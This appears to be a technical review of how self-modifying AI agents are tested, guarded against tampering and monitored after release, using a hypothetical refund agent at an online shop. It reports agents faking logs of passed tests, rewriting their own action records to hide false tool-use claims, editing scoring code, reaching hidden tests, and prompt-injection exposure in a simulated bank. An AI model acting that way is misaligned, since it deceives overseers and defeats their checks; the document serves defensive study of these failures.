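Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, measured how much agents lose while their scores improve. They ran four self-modification methods on two harnesses and two benchmarks, producing 16 lineages. Every agent used GPT-5.4 with fixed weights. The MiniSWE harness let agents edit its source code, whereas Codex let them edit only its outer layers, such as prompts, skills and configuration. The benchmarks were 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank and 89 command-line tasks. The researchers ran each original agent, and the final agent selected from each lineage, eight times on every task.

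The study measured reliability, the average success rate, and coverage, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in eight attempts. Reliability rose in 11 lineages and coverage in ten. But all 16 final agents lost between two and ten tasks that the original agent had covered, while gaining between one and 15. In one banking lineage, reliability rose by 5.2 points while the agent gained 13 tasks and lost ten.

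Some of these losses are probably due to chance. An unchanged agent that solves a task one time in eight has a 34% chance of failing all eight new attempts. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a banking task that one original agent solved five times and its descendant never solved. The descendant opened the customer's checking account, then ended the conversation without opening the savings account or completing the funding.

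The researchers also tested whether a stricter gate would help. They took four versions from each lineage: the original, the final agent, the last valid candidate and one from around the middle of the search. They compared each method's own gate with the stricter one, which required a higher success rate than the version being replaced and an average loss of at most 0.05 per task. The stricter gate used two runs on each of 19 or 20 tasks. They then used eight runs on a separate set of tasks to identify the best of the four versions.

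The original gates kept the best version in 15 lineages, while the stricter gate kept it in only six. Three of the four methods accepted every valid version whose tests finished, so the original gates' result is less impressive than it looks. The stricter gate still did poorly, keeping the best version in only three of the 13 lineages where an evolved version was best. In its other three successes, the best version was the original agent, which the gate always kept.

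Random variation makes a limit of this kind stricter than it appears. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task, and a tester runs it twice and then runs an identical copy twice. If the tester counts losses but ignores gains, the copy will show an average loss of 0.19. If slightly more than a quarter of the tasks were like this, an exact copy would typically exceed the 0.05 limit. An operator can correct for this by running the current version against itself to measure how much apparent loss comes from chance.

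Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve, one of the four methods. The revised version, Audit-Guided Evolution, changes four steps:

- When several versions tie for the highest score, it develops one that has lost the fewest tasks relative to the original agent.
- It diagnoses problems from records of what the agent did, without showing the diagnosing model the benchmark scores.
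- It tells the agent to link each edit to an observed problem, check what depends on the edited part, and preserve behaviour that works.
- Its gate adopts a candidate that scores higher than its parent, or one that scores the same and costs less to run.

Reliability rose by 3.5 to 7.9 points over the original agents and was higher than A-Evolve's in all four settings. In the four settings, the new method lost 2, 5, 2 and 1 of the originally covered tasks, compared with 6, 8, 2 and 3 for A-Evolve. These results are encouraging, but they come from one run per setting, and the researchers developed the revisions from their findings on the same two benchmarks. The gate still does not limit losses, so an operator who needs to protect particular behaviour would have to add a limit.

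### Changes that pass separately

Self-Harness tests each edit alone and then merges all those that pass. The next round measures the merged harness as its new starting point, but the published algorithm has no step for rejecting it. It needs one because two useful edits together can do worse than one of them alone. Wang and colleagues found that in one banking agent, changing the tool interface alone raised reliability by 7.0 points and changing the strategy alone raised it by 4.6, but making both changes raised it by only 5.2.

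Changes that lower reliability individually can also raise it when combined. In one command-line agent, two groups of changes each lowered reliability when the researchers added them separately to the original, but together they raised it from 69.9% to 72.6%. A gate that required each group to pass alone would have rejected both. An operator therefore has to test the complete version that will run, whatever the results for its parts.

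Checking the text of an agent's instructions can reveal some conflicts before any test. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) store the instructions as a graph. Each node is a rule or fact, and links record that one supports another, refines it or comes before it in a procedure. When an update changes a node, a language model searches nearby nodes for contradictions and duplicates and repairs any it finds. This lets the model focus on related instructions instead of reading a long document each time.

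In tests on simulated telecom support with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the GRACE method raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts from 9.1% to 66.1%, averaged over five runs of ten updates each. With ordinary text instructions, the share reached 19.1%. A version of GRACE that kept the graph but skipped the search for conflicts reached 45.8% after six updates and then fell to 24.8%.

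The comparison favours local checks, but GRACE made about six model calls per update while the text version made one, and the extra computing may explain part of the difference. A whole run cost only slightly more with GRACE ($42.59) than with ordinary text ($40.48). GRACE covers only the instruction text, so it would not have compared the refund agent's memory note with its workflow unless the shop had put both in the same graph.

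### A before-and-after audit of a banking agent

*Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, 2026) is a good model for comparing an agent with an earlier version of itself. Li and Zhu used AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank with 16 families of tasks, 11 tools, and prompt-injection attacks in the text that the tools return.

Li and Zhu first tested the program that checks for success in each family. They gave each program a correct final state and then wrong ones, such as a payment to the wrong recipient or no action at all. Four of the 16 programs accepted a wrong state. Two could do so because of a record that existed before the agent acted, one did not check the recipient, and one accepted every state. Li and Zhu repaired three and dropped the fourth before running any agent.

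Each task family had six variants. The agent learned from two variants of each of 11 families, and one of the learning methods used a third to decide whether to adopt a change. The other three were unavailable until every evolved version was final, and the software raised an error if anything requested them early. Four other families were not used for learning at all.

Li and Zhu compared three learning methods using the model Qwen 3.7 Flash. SkillOpt writes a document of skills, ReasoningBank stores lessons in memory, and Agent Workflow Memory records workflows. All three learned from the same 22 records of ordinary work, which contained no attacks. Li and Zhu ran the whole process three times from the beginning, giving three separate lineages for each method. They paired every result with the original agent's result on the same task variant, so they could count gains and losses instead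 of only comparing averages.

| Result | Original agent | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Cases newly right / newly wrong, of 135 | – | 23 / 10 | 25 / 9 |
| Attacks whose text reached the model | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attack success once the text reached the model | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attack success overall | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
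| Attacked cases with unauthorised account changes | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

No attack succeeded unless its text reached the model, so the overall success rate is exposure multiplied by success once exposed. For SkillOpt it went from

$$0.820 \times 0.605 = 0.496 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.943 \times 0.562 = 0.530$$

The evolved agent complied less often with the attacks it read, but it read more of them. The change in exposure alone would have raised attack success to about 57%, while the change in compliance alone would have lowered it to about 46%. The learned skills included instructions to inspect transaction histories and files before acting, which is sensible for ordinary work but also exposes the agent to more of the attacker's text.

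The two factors need different fixes. Training the agent to resist malicious instructions would reduce compliance, while restricting what it reads or filtering text before it reaches the model would reduce exposure. An operator who knew only the overall rate could not tell which factor had worsened.

ReasoningBank improved performance on ordinary tasks more than SkillOpt did without raising attack success, so an agent can become more useful without becoming more vulnerable to attack. However, unauthorised account changes remained slightly above the original rate. Li and Zhu measured these changes by replaying the correct actions from the same starting state and comparing the final accounts. This method caught harm that the attack success rate missed, such as money sent to a recipient whom neither the user nor the attacker had named.

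A fall in attack success is reassuring only if the agent still completes ordinary tasks. With the third method, Agent Workflow Memory, attack success fell to 19.5%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, to 31.9%. In 380 of 540 runs, the agent called no tools because it wrote its actions as text in a format that the software did not execute. After the researchers removed the incompatible tags, attack success rose to 57.5%.

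SkillOpt increased completed tasks, exposure and unauthorised changes in all three lineages, but overall attack success rose by 7.3 and 10.4 percentage points in two and fell by 7.4 in the third. An operator who had evolved only one agent could have concluded that attacks had become more successful or less successful, depending on the lineage.

The losses on ordinary tasks need similar caution, because two runs of the unchanged agent disagreed in 10 of 135 comparisons. About five of SkillOpt's ten losses could therefore be chance. SkillOpt improved ordinary work by 9.6 points overall but by only 2.8 on the 12 families whose tests needed no repair, so the result depends heavily on the repaired tests. The study's method can be used on other systems, but its percentages do not transfer, because it covers only one main model, one round of learning and a bank without defences against injection.

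### Comparing with the audited version as well

Most of these gates compare a candidate only with the version it would replace, so losses can build up over successive versions even while the score rises.

Suppose the audited version solves 70 of 100 tasks. Each of five successive changes fixes five tasks that the audited version failed and breaks two that it solved. Each change contributes 0.05 on failed tasks and alters less than 4% of the tasks its predecessor solved, so all five pass the two gates used earlier.

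| Version | Tasks solved, of 100 | Of the audited version's 70 | Audited tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 70 | 70 | 0% |
| After change 1 | 73 | 68 | 3% |
| After change 2 | 76 | 66 | 6% |
| After change 3 | 79 | 64 | 9% |
| After change 4 | 82 | 62 | 11% |
| After change 5 | 85 | 60 | 14% |

The score has risen by 15 points, but the agent now fails one in seven of the tasks that the audited version handled. The gate misses this because it compares each change only with the version just before it, so a task broken by one change counts as an existing failure in the next comparison. Applying the same 4% limit against the audited version would stop the second change.

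Cai and colleagues derive a limit on the total change from the starting agent, but it loosens with every adoption. With the figures in this example, the limit exceeds 1 at the third adoption. The average change can't be more than 1, so the limit then no longer excludes anything. Directly measuring the difference from the audited version is more useful.

Comparing a candidate only with the audited version is not enough. A candidate that solved 78 tasks would beat the audited version but be worse than the current one, which solves 85. Comparing it with the current version too shows which change caused a loss, while the reviewer still has only one change to examine.

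### A written adoption procedure

The shop could write down the following procedure and apply it to every change to the refund agent.

1. **Describe the change.** Record which part it alters, which observed failure it should fix and what it might break. Self-Harness requires a similar record with each proposal.

2. **Load it without releasing it.** *AgentEvolver* (2026) separates checking that a new component loads correctly from judging whether it deserves to stay, and archives each version. That system may activate a component provisionally before judging it. The shop should do so only in a sandbox with no access to real payments.

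3. **Check the tests.** Give each one a correct result, a missing action, a wrong amount and a wrong recipient. Repair any test that accepts a wrong result before running the candidate. Keep the tests and their records where the candidate cannot alter them.

4. **Set the limits in advance.** Write down the smallest worthwhile gain, the largest acceptable loss against each earlier version, and the number of test runs. Record how many candidates the loop has tried, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

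5. **Apply the absolute rules first.** Reject any candidate that can pay more than $50 on an order without staff approval, or refund a parcel that is merely late. No improvement in ratings offsets this.

6. **Run three versions on the same sealed conversations.** Test the candidate, the current version and the audited version several times each, using the same vendor's model. Run the audited version a second time to measure how often an unchanged agent differs from itself. Include unrequested offers of refunds and orders with several damaged items.

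7. **Count gains and losses separately.** Require a gain over the current version that chance is unlikely to explain. Apply the limit on losses against both earlier versions, and examine small groups of customers and rare, expensive errors on their own.

8. **Repeat the comparison under attack.** Report how often malicious text reaches the model, how often the agent then obeys it, and how often money moves without authority. Check that the agent is still completing ordinary work.

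9. **Test the exact combination that will run.** If the shop adopts several changes together, test them together, with the current memory, tools and workflow in place.

10. **Keep the current version if the evidence is inconclusive.** Archive a promising candidate so that staff can test it further. In Wang and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring agent in a group never gave the largest average improvement when they developed it further, so a weaker candidate may still be a useful starting point.

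11. **Record the decision and replace the test conversations.** Save the adopted version, the results and the name of the person who approved it. Use new sealed conversations for the next candidate, and keep the audited version available for comparison.

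## Reviewing changes for tampering with tests and records

The shop's adoption procedure depends on software that runs a candidate, scores its behaviour, compares the scores and saves the result. If the candidate can edit any of this software, it can be adopted without improving. More test runs will not help, because the scores used to calculate the statistics may be false. *L3M* (2026), which presents a harness for agents that extend themselves, explains that formal proof has the same weakness. A change that breaks a theorem about the system normally fails to build, but it can build if it also rewrites the theorem.

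### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It starts as a fixed language model with two tools, a command runner and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still run and edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

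Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. Its new features included finer control over file edits and a step that makes several attempts and picks the best. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of a second benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Much of the gain was probably real, because tampering with SWE-bench scores would not have improved the results on Polyglot.

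According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by the company that co-developed the system, the agent sometimes wrote a log of tests passing without having run them, then later read the log and treated the tests as passed. In a side experiment, the researchers therefore scored the agent from 0 to 2 for not inventing tool use and had the system work on improving that score for 150 rounds.

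One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 with changes that reduced false reports of tool use. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still made such reports. It had changed how it recorded its actions, despite explicit instructions not to, so the evidence needed to detect them was missing from its records.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it. But the detector relied on records that the agent's code produced, so hiding the detector could not fully protect the score. Sakana AI credits the archive's traceable history of changes with exposing the problem.

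### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, propose a way to classify such changes. They first identify which of five roles the affected code performs:

- **Execution** loads, configures and runs a version.
- **Evaluation** turns its output into a score or judgement.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep or develop.
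- **Recording** saves versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes versions, memory or other material to later rounds.

They then identify which of seven obligations the change breaks. The examples in the table are invented.

| Obligation | What must hold | A breach at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The score treats every closed conversation as a solved problem |
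| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents | The saved rating differs from the one the customer gave |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the required procedure | The loop adopts a version after one test run instead of the required two |
| Authorisation and access boundaries | Actions stay within what the system may do and reach | A candidate opens the sealed test conversations |
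| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its identity, contents and validity | The refund limit in the policy check changes |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the right version, run and source | One version's score appears under another version's name |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when someone relies on the set | Failed conversations are missing from the average |

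A reviewer applies both classifications by comparing the code before and after a change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the change raised the score. A programming mistake can therefore count as "tampering". The refund agent's third change was only meant to shorten conversations, but it would probably count as tampering, specifically a breach of procedural integrity in execution.

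### Testing automated reviewers

Real changes are not labelled to show which edits are tampering, so Wang, Zhang and Shao took recorded changes from three self-modifying systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. The same model wrote both, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by writing style.

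In the evaluation's first task (1,765 samples), the reviewer judged whether particular lines were tampering, so guessing would be right about half the time. In the second (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampering within the whole change, which is closer to an operator's job. Costs are for the full set of samples.

| Reviewer | Correct on given lines | Cost (US dollars) | Tampering found in whole changes | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost (US dollars) |
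|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 96.80 | 84.2% | 9.4% | 168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 64.60 | 86.7% | 9.3% | 244.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 26.20 | 79.0% | 6.2% | 93.00 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 2.90 | 74.9% | 6.3% | 7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 51.80 | 59.8% | 3.2% | 120.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 38.10 | 58.7% | 7.4% | 68.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 9.90 | 24.8% | 0.2% | 14.70 |
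| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 1.70 | 48.2% | 35.2% | 3.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 53.5% | 1.70 | 83.4% | 81.2% | 3.50 |

Luna searched each whole change for less than half a cent, about 3% of Sol's cost, and found 74.9% of the tampering, compared with Sol's 86.7%. Training the small Qwen model made it flag nearly everything, including 81.2% of the benign edits. fastText, a simple classifier based on the words in the code, was right only 56.2% of the time when given the lines to check, so a keyword filter is unlikely to be enough.

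Reviewers were much worse at explaining what was wrong. When searching whole changes, Luna found the tampering and named the right role for 40.2% of the tampered edits, and the right obligation for 46.0%. The best reviewers reached 53.3% for roles and 61.3% for obligations.

These scores are for tampering that one model wrote on request, using real cases as examples. Tampering that arises during a system's own search may be easier or harder to find.

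### What the reviewer flagged in real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then used Luna to review published runs of five systems. ADAS designs new agents and stores them in an archive. AFlow searches for better workflows, as it did in the earlier safety experiments. Hyperagents is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and according to *Hyperagents* (2026), its agents can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. The fifth system, ScientistOne, does automated research. It does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can change their workspaces and shared settings.

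| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not available |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In the two long-running systems, Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had no ancestors with findings.

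An edit can last because nothing removes it, as with harmful changes that are kept along with useful ones. The persistence of the flagged edits therefore does not show that they helped those agents win.

The type of finding also differed by system. Luna assigned 59% of Hyperagents' findings to evaluation, 42% of ADAS's to execution, and 30% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's to recording. These proportions are rough because Luna often named the wrong role. AFlow and ScientistOne also had only 21 and 17 findings, respectively.

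### How many flags could be false alarms

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign edits that the researchers had inserted. That sounds low, but an iteration counts as flagged if even one of its edits is. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ benign edits is

$$1 - (1-0.063)^n$$

With ten edits per iteration, a system that never tampered could have about 48% of its iterations flagged. False alarms alone would produce the published rates if a clean iteration contained about 3 edits for AFlow, 5 for ScientistOne, 15 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 20 for Hyperagents and 29 for ADAS. Those numbers are not implausible, since real changes often contain many edits across several files.

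Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so correcting only for false alarms could underestimate the true rate. If each iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine had ten edits, with at most one tampering edit, Luna would flag 48% of clean iterations and 86% of tampered ones. The published flagged rate of 63.1% would then mean that about 40% of iterations contained tampering. With five edits per iteration, the estimate would be about 67%. With 20, Luna would flag 73% of clean iterations, which is more than the published rate, so that rate would not be evidence of tampering.

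The independence assumption may be wrong too. Luna reviews all of an iteration's edits in one call, so a confusing change could cause several errors at once. This would concentrate the false alarms in fewer iterations. In the extreme case, where Luna flags either all of an iteration's benign edits or none of them, it would flag only 6.3% of clean iterations.

The ADAS results suggest a different pattern. ADAS averaged 1.12 findings per iteration. If these were independent false alarms, nearly a third of iterations should have had none, but only 15.4% did. ADAS may have broken an obligation in most iterations, or Luna may have kept flagging the same harmless feature.

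The 6.3% rate may also be wrong for real code. The inserted benign edits were deliberately similar to tampering, and an ordinary edit, such as a clearer prompt, might cause fewer false alarms. Only a check on real changes can settle this. Wang, Zhang and Shao manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings for this purpose, but they left the result to a supplement. Without the share of findings that held up, readers cannot use the inspection to correct the published rates. Checking flagged edits also cannot show how much tampering Luna missed.

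The same doubt applies to the findings in the final agents. With ten benign edits per iteration, false alarms would average 0.63 per iteration and accumulate to about five over eight generations of clean changes. The audit is good evidence that early edits can survive a long search, but weaker evidence about how many of them were tampering.

### Moving the scorer out of reach

An operator can prevent some kinds of tampering without knowing how often it happens. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that could edit the code used to score their work. The researchers told the agents to improve results on three machine-learning tasks, including predicting credit risk. In half of the ordinary runs, the agent tried to change the scoring code or the reported score. None of these attempts succeeded when the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the code kept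 elsewhere.

The finding that agents edited the scorer half the time does not establish a general rate, because the study used only two small, older models and two agent designs. The rate was the same for both models, but it could be an average of one design that edited the scorer almost every time and another that almost never did. The protection made ordinary runs about 25% to 31% longer.

In separate runs, the researchers tested each protection with scripted attacks. An outside scorer did not stop a program from training on the test data, and blocking access to the test data did not protect the scorer. Only the two protections together stopped both attacks, which they did in all 120 runs for each model. Held-out tasks therefore need protection from reading as well as writing. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that agents in the Hyperagents and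 Darwin Gödel Machine set-ups could reach hidden tests and reference answers. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and its fix.

Several recent systems build the separation into their structure. In *Veritas* (2026), the code that generates verifiers and the code that scores them never import each other, and the improvement loop rejects any edit outside a list of permitted files. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides a research agent into an editable part and a protected "kernel". The agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills and memory. The kernel contains the scorers, private tasks, archive and spending limits, and it records tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's account. It rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file, and holds unusually large gains for a person to review.

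Ganesan's results also show that separation doesn't solve every problem. Agents exploited lenient scorers four times without editing them, usually within one iteration. In another run, an agent wrote a scorer that ranked results in the wrong direction, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. Separation has had little testing on actual self-modification, because only one change that the system proposed to make to itself reached the gate, and it failed on cost.

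In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer more evidence that a protected scorer still allows progress. Their system, AIDE², tested 99 rewrites of a research agent and adopted seven. The agent saw one set of scores while working, but a fixed rule chose between versions using private scores. The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks. On a separate family of tasks, the rate of reward hacking, meaning higher scores without the intended result, fell from 55% to 32%. The researchers did not run a comparison with an unprotected scorer, so the result does not show that keeping the selection scores private caused the fall.

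Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *who evaluates the evaluator* that with a permanently fixed evaluator, their search stalled once the candidates were good enough to look alike. Their system lets evaluators evolve too, but freezes them between checkpoints so that no candidate can change the evaluator currently scoring it. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it is reliably better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then erases the old evaluator's scores.

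This is a reasonable compromise, although the runs were short and the evaluators can be no more trustworthy than the fixed examples. About nine in ten accepted edits also changed code that the coding agent and its reviewer shared, so an operator who copied the design would need to check how such edits affect both.

### Separation and review at the online shop

Besides protecting the weights and deployment settings, the shop should stop the coding agent from editing the rating formula or the test conversations. It should also run each test from an account that neither agent controls.

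| Item | Can a candidate write to it? | Can a candidate read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory, tools and workflow | Yes, in a sandbox copy | Yes |
| Scoring code and rating formula | No | No |
| Sealed test conversations | No | Only the customer's messages, while the test runs |
| Expected results | No | No |
| Logs of tool calls and payments | No, the test runner and payment service write them | Only for practice conversations |
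| Archive, selection rule and deployment settings | No | Only what it needs to propose a change |

The logs need particular care because of what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the refund agent reports its own payments, even a protected scorer can receive false information. The scorer should instead take the amounts from the payment service, which records what it paid.

The shop can then review every change in two steps. First, a simple program rejects any change that touches a protected file, whether or not the edit is harmful. Second, an automated reviewer reads the complete difference between the old and new versions, and a person examines whatever it flags. The person should see the edited lines as well as the agent's description of them.

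If each change contained ten edits, a reviewer as accurate as Luna would send about 48 of every 100 clean changes to staff. Limiting changes to three edits would reduce this to about 18. The number of false alarms per edit would stay the same, but staff could resolve each alarm faster and would have less unrelated code to read.

Unflagged changes still need some checking because the reviewer sometimes misses tampering. Staff can read a random sample of them in full. They can also insert matched benign and tampered edits into copies of old changes, as Wang, Zhang and Shao did, to measure the reviewer's errors on their own code. The first changes after approval deserve the closest reading because every later version may inherit them.

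## Monitoring, tracing and undoing changes after release

Some harmful changes will get past both the tests and the reviewers, and their effects will appear only in live conversations. The shop then has to notice that the agent's behaviour has changed, find the version where the change began, and undo it. All three steps depend on records the shop must start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### What to record

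| Record | What the shop stores | What it would have shown about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version hashes | Hashes of the model, memory, tools and workflow, attached to every conversation and payment | The memory changed on the day the agent stored its note about late parcels |
| Probe tasks | Results of a fixed set of invented conversations, run every day on a copy that staff then discard | Nothing, unless one of the invented customers asked where a late parcel was |
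| Action rates | How often the agent offers refunds, pays them and runs the policy check | In the third month, the policy check stopped running in most conversations |
| State changes | Order and payment records before and after each conversation, taken from the payment service | One order received $120 without staff approval |

A separate hash for each part is more useful than a single hash for the whole agent. The refund agent may write to its memory after every conversation, so a combined hash would change thousands of times a day and staff would soon ignore it. With separate hashes, they would see that the workflow had changed once that month.

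Probe tasks must continue as long as the agent can change. The simulated service agent that learned to associate refunds with high ratings behaved safely for about 60 rounds before it collapsed, so a month of good results would not justify stopping them.

State changes can reveal harm that nobody thought to look for in the conversations. They can also be checked against absolute rules, without statistics. For example, payments should stop at once if a single order receives more than $50 without approval.

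### A test for a rising rate of bad actions

Other failures are tolerable at a low rate, but the shop needs to know when that rate rises. Suppose staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day and mark each one acceptable or bad. The audited version handled 1% of conversations badly, and the shop wants to know quickly if the figure reaches 3%.

Daily counts are a poor guide to whether the rate of bad conversations has changed, because they vary by chance. Staff would expect two bad conversations a day at the old rate and six at the new rate of 3%. An alarm set to go off at five bad conversations would do so on about one day in 20 at the old rate, and would fail to go off on more than a quarter of days at the new one.

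A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test does better because it carries evidence forward from one conversation to the next. A bad conversation is three times as likely at a 3% rate as at a 1% rate, while an acceptable one is slightly less likely (0.97 against 0.99). Comparing the logarithms of these ratios gives the weight of each observation:

$$\frac{\ln(0.03/0.01)}{\ln(0.99/0.97)} \approx 54$$

One bad conversation is therefore as strong evidence for the higher rate as 54 acceptable ones are against it. The shop keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by 54 for each bad conversation and falls by 1 for each acceptable one, but never goes below zero. Without that floor, a long good record would build up a large negative score, which later bad behaviour would have to cancel before raising an alarm.

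At a 1% rate, the score falls by an average of 0.45 per conversation when it is above zero. At 3%, it rises by an average of 0.65. The alarm threshold determines how often the test is wrong and how long it takes. The table gives averages for a score that starts at zero.

| Alarm threshold | Conversations before a false alarm, at 1% | Conversations before a true alarm, at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,800 (14 days) | 190 (1 day) |
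| 200 | 8,500 (6 weeks) | 260 (1.3 days) |
| 250 | 24,000 (4 months) | 340 (1.7 days) |
| 300 | 68,000 (11 months) | 420 (2.1 days) |

Staff read only one conversation in 50, so the delay affects more conversations than the table shows. The agent would handle about 290 conversations badly before the alarm at the lowest threshold and about 630 at the highest. Doubling the threshold makes false alarms about 24 times rarer but only slightly more than doubles the delay. A shop able to investigate a false alarm every six weeks might choose 200.

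The test is slower to detect small rises. If the true rate is below about 1.8%, the score still tends to fall, so the alarm goes off only when several bad conversations happen close together by chance. After a rise from 1% to 1.5%, that would take about eight days on average with a threshold of 200, and about three weeks with a threshold of 300. To detect small rises sooner, the shop could run a second score with weights chosen for them. The calculation assumes that bad conversations occur independently, but a storm that delays hundreds of parcels may produce many at once and set off a false alarm.

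For a self-modifying agent, the score should carry over from one version to the next. If the shop reset it at every change, an agent that changed several times a day might never go long enough between resets for the score to raise an alarm. The comparison rate should also stay at the audited 1%, because updating it to match recent behaviour would make slow drift look normal.

### The Agent Stability Index

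Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single number for many kinds of change at once. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups:

- **Response consistency (weight 0.30):** the similarity of answers to equivalent requests, the similarity of the reasoning behind them, and how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.
- **Tool use (0.25):** which tools the agent chooses, in what order, and with what inputs.
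- **Coordination (0.25):** how often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each agent keeps to its role.
- **Behavioural boundaries (0.20):** the length of answers, new kinds of error, and how often people have to intervene.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the three measures in each group and then takes a weighted sum of those averages. An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software recalculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

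The paper's results all come from 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. Half of the workflows that drifted did so detectably within 73 interactions. Workflows with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from how Rath modelled the agents, so they cannot show how often or how fast real agents drift. The limitations section refers to data from financial-services applications, but the methods section describes only simulations.

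Some of the reported damage is also used to define drift. Rath found that people intervened about three times as often in drifted workflows, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures in the drift index.

The weights create a more practical problem because no single measure contributes more than 0.10, so one could fall from 1 to 0 while the index stayed at 0.90 or above. The whole behavioural-boundaries group could fall to zero and leave the index at 0.80, still above the alarm level. The list of measures is therefore more useful than the total. If the shop had watched the tool measures separately, it would have seen the refund agent start using its new payment tool. It could ignore the coordination measures, because it has only one customer-service agent.

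### Finding the version where the behaviour began

After an alarm, staff need to find the first version that behaves badly. If they have kept every version, they can run the failing conversation on each in turn, but a binary search is faster. They test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad one, and repeat, so 200 versions need only about eight steps. The method assumes that once the behaviour appears, every later version has it. If the agent fails only some of the time, each step needs several runs.

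The first bad version may introduce only the last of several changes that together caused the problem. In the refund agent's case, the search would lead to the workflow change in the third month, but the unchecked refunds also depended on the memory note from the first. Staff can find both causes by taking the first bad version and removing its accumulated changes one at a time. Removing either the note or the new workflow stops the unchecked refunds.

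Tracing is harder when agents copy code from one another, because the harmful change may have begun in a different agent. In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) built histories in which they knew where the harmful change began. Groups of three to seven coding agents evolved a program that decides how to handle requests. The researchers planted a change that let one kind of request skip confirmation, then let other agents adopt and revise the code. In some histories, they also planted the same fault in an unrelated agent before the true source had it.

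Their method receives the saved code, its timestamps, a test that reproduces the fault and the name of the function involved. It does not see the record of who copied from whom. It works in five steps:

1. Find the earliest version of the audited agent that fails the test.
2. Pick the three other agents whose code for that function is most similar.
3. From each, take the most similar version and, if there is one, the first version that fails the test. Put their code for the function into the audited agent's program.
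4. Run each combined program on 23 fixed inputs and the fault test, and keep the candidates that reproduce the audited agent's behaviour on all of them.
5. Choose the best match, preferring the earliest in a tie, and repeat the search from there in case that agent also copied the code.

The fixed inputs help to distinguish copying from coincidence, because two agents may share a fault by chance but are less likely to also behave alike on everything else.

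On 158 queries, the method identified the exact agent and version the fault came from, or correctly reported that it had no outside source, 96.8% of the time. Testing every version of every agent, without repeating the search upstream, was right 77.2% of the time. Its errors came mainly from stopping at an agent that had only passed the code on. Choosing the earliest faulty version anywhere was right 42.4% of the time, and comparing the programs' text was right 20.9% of the time. Yu and Cui had refined their method on these histories, so a further 34 queries on new histories are a fairer test. Their method answered all 34 correctly, while testing every version answered 22 correctly.

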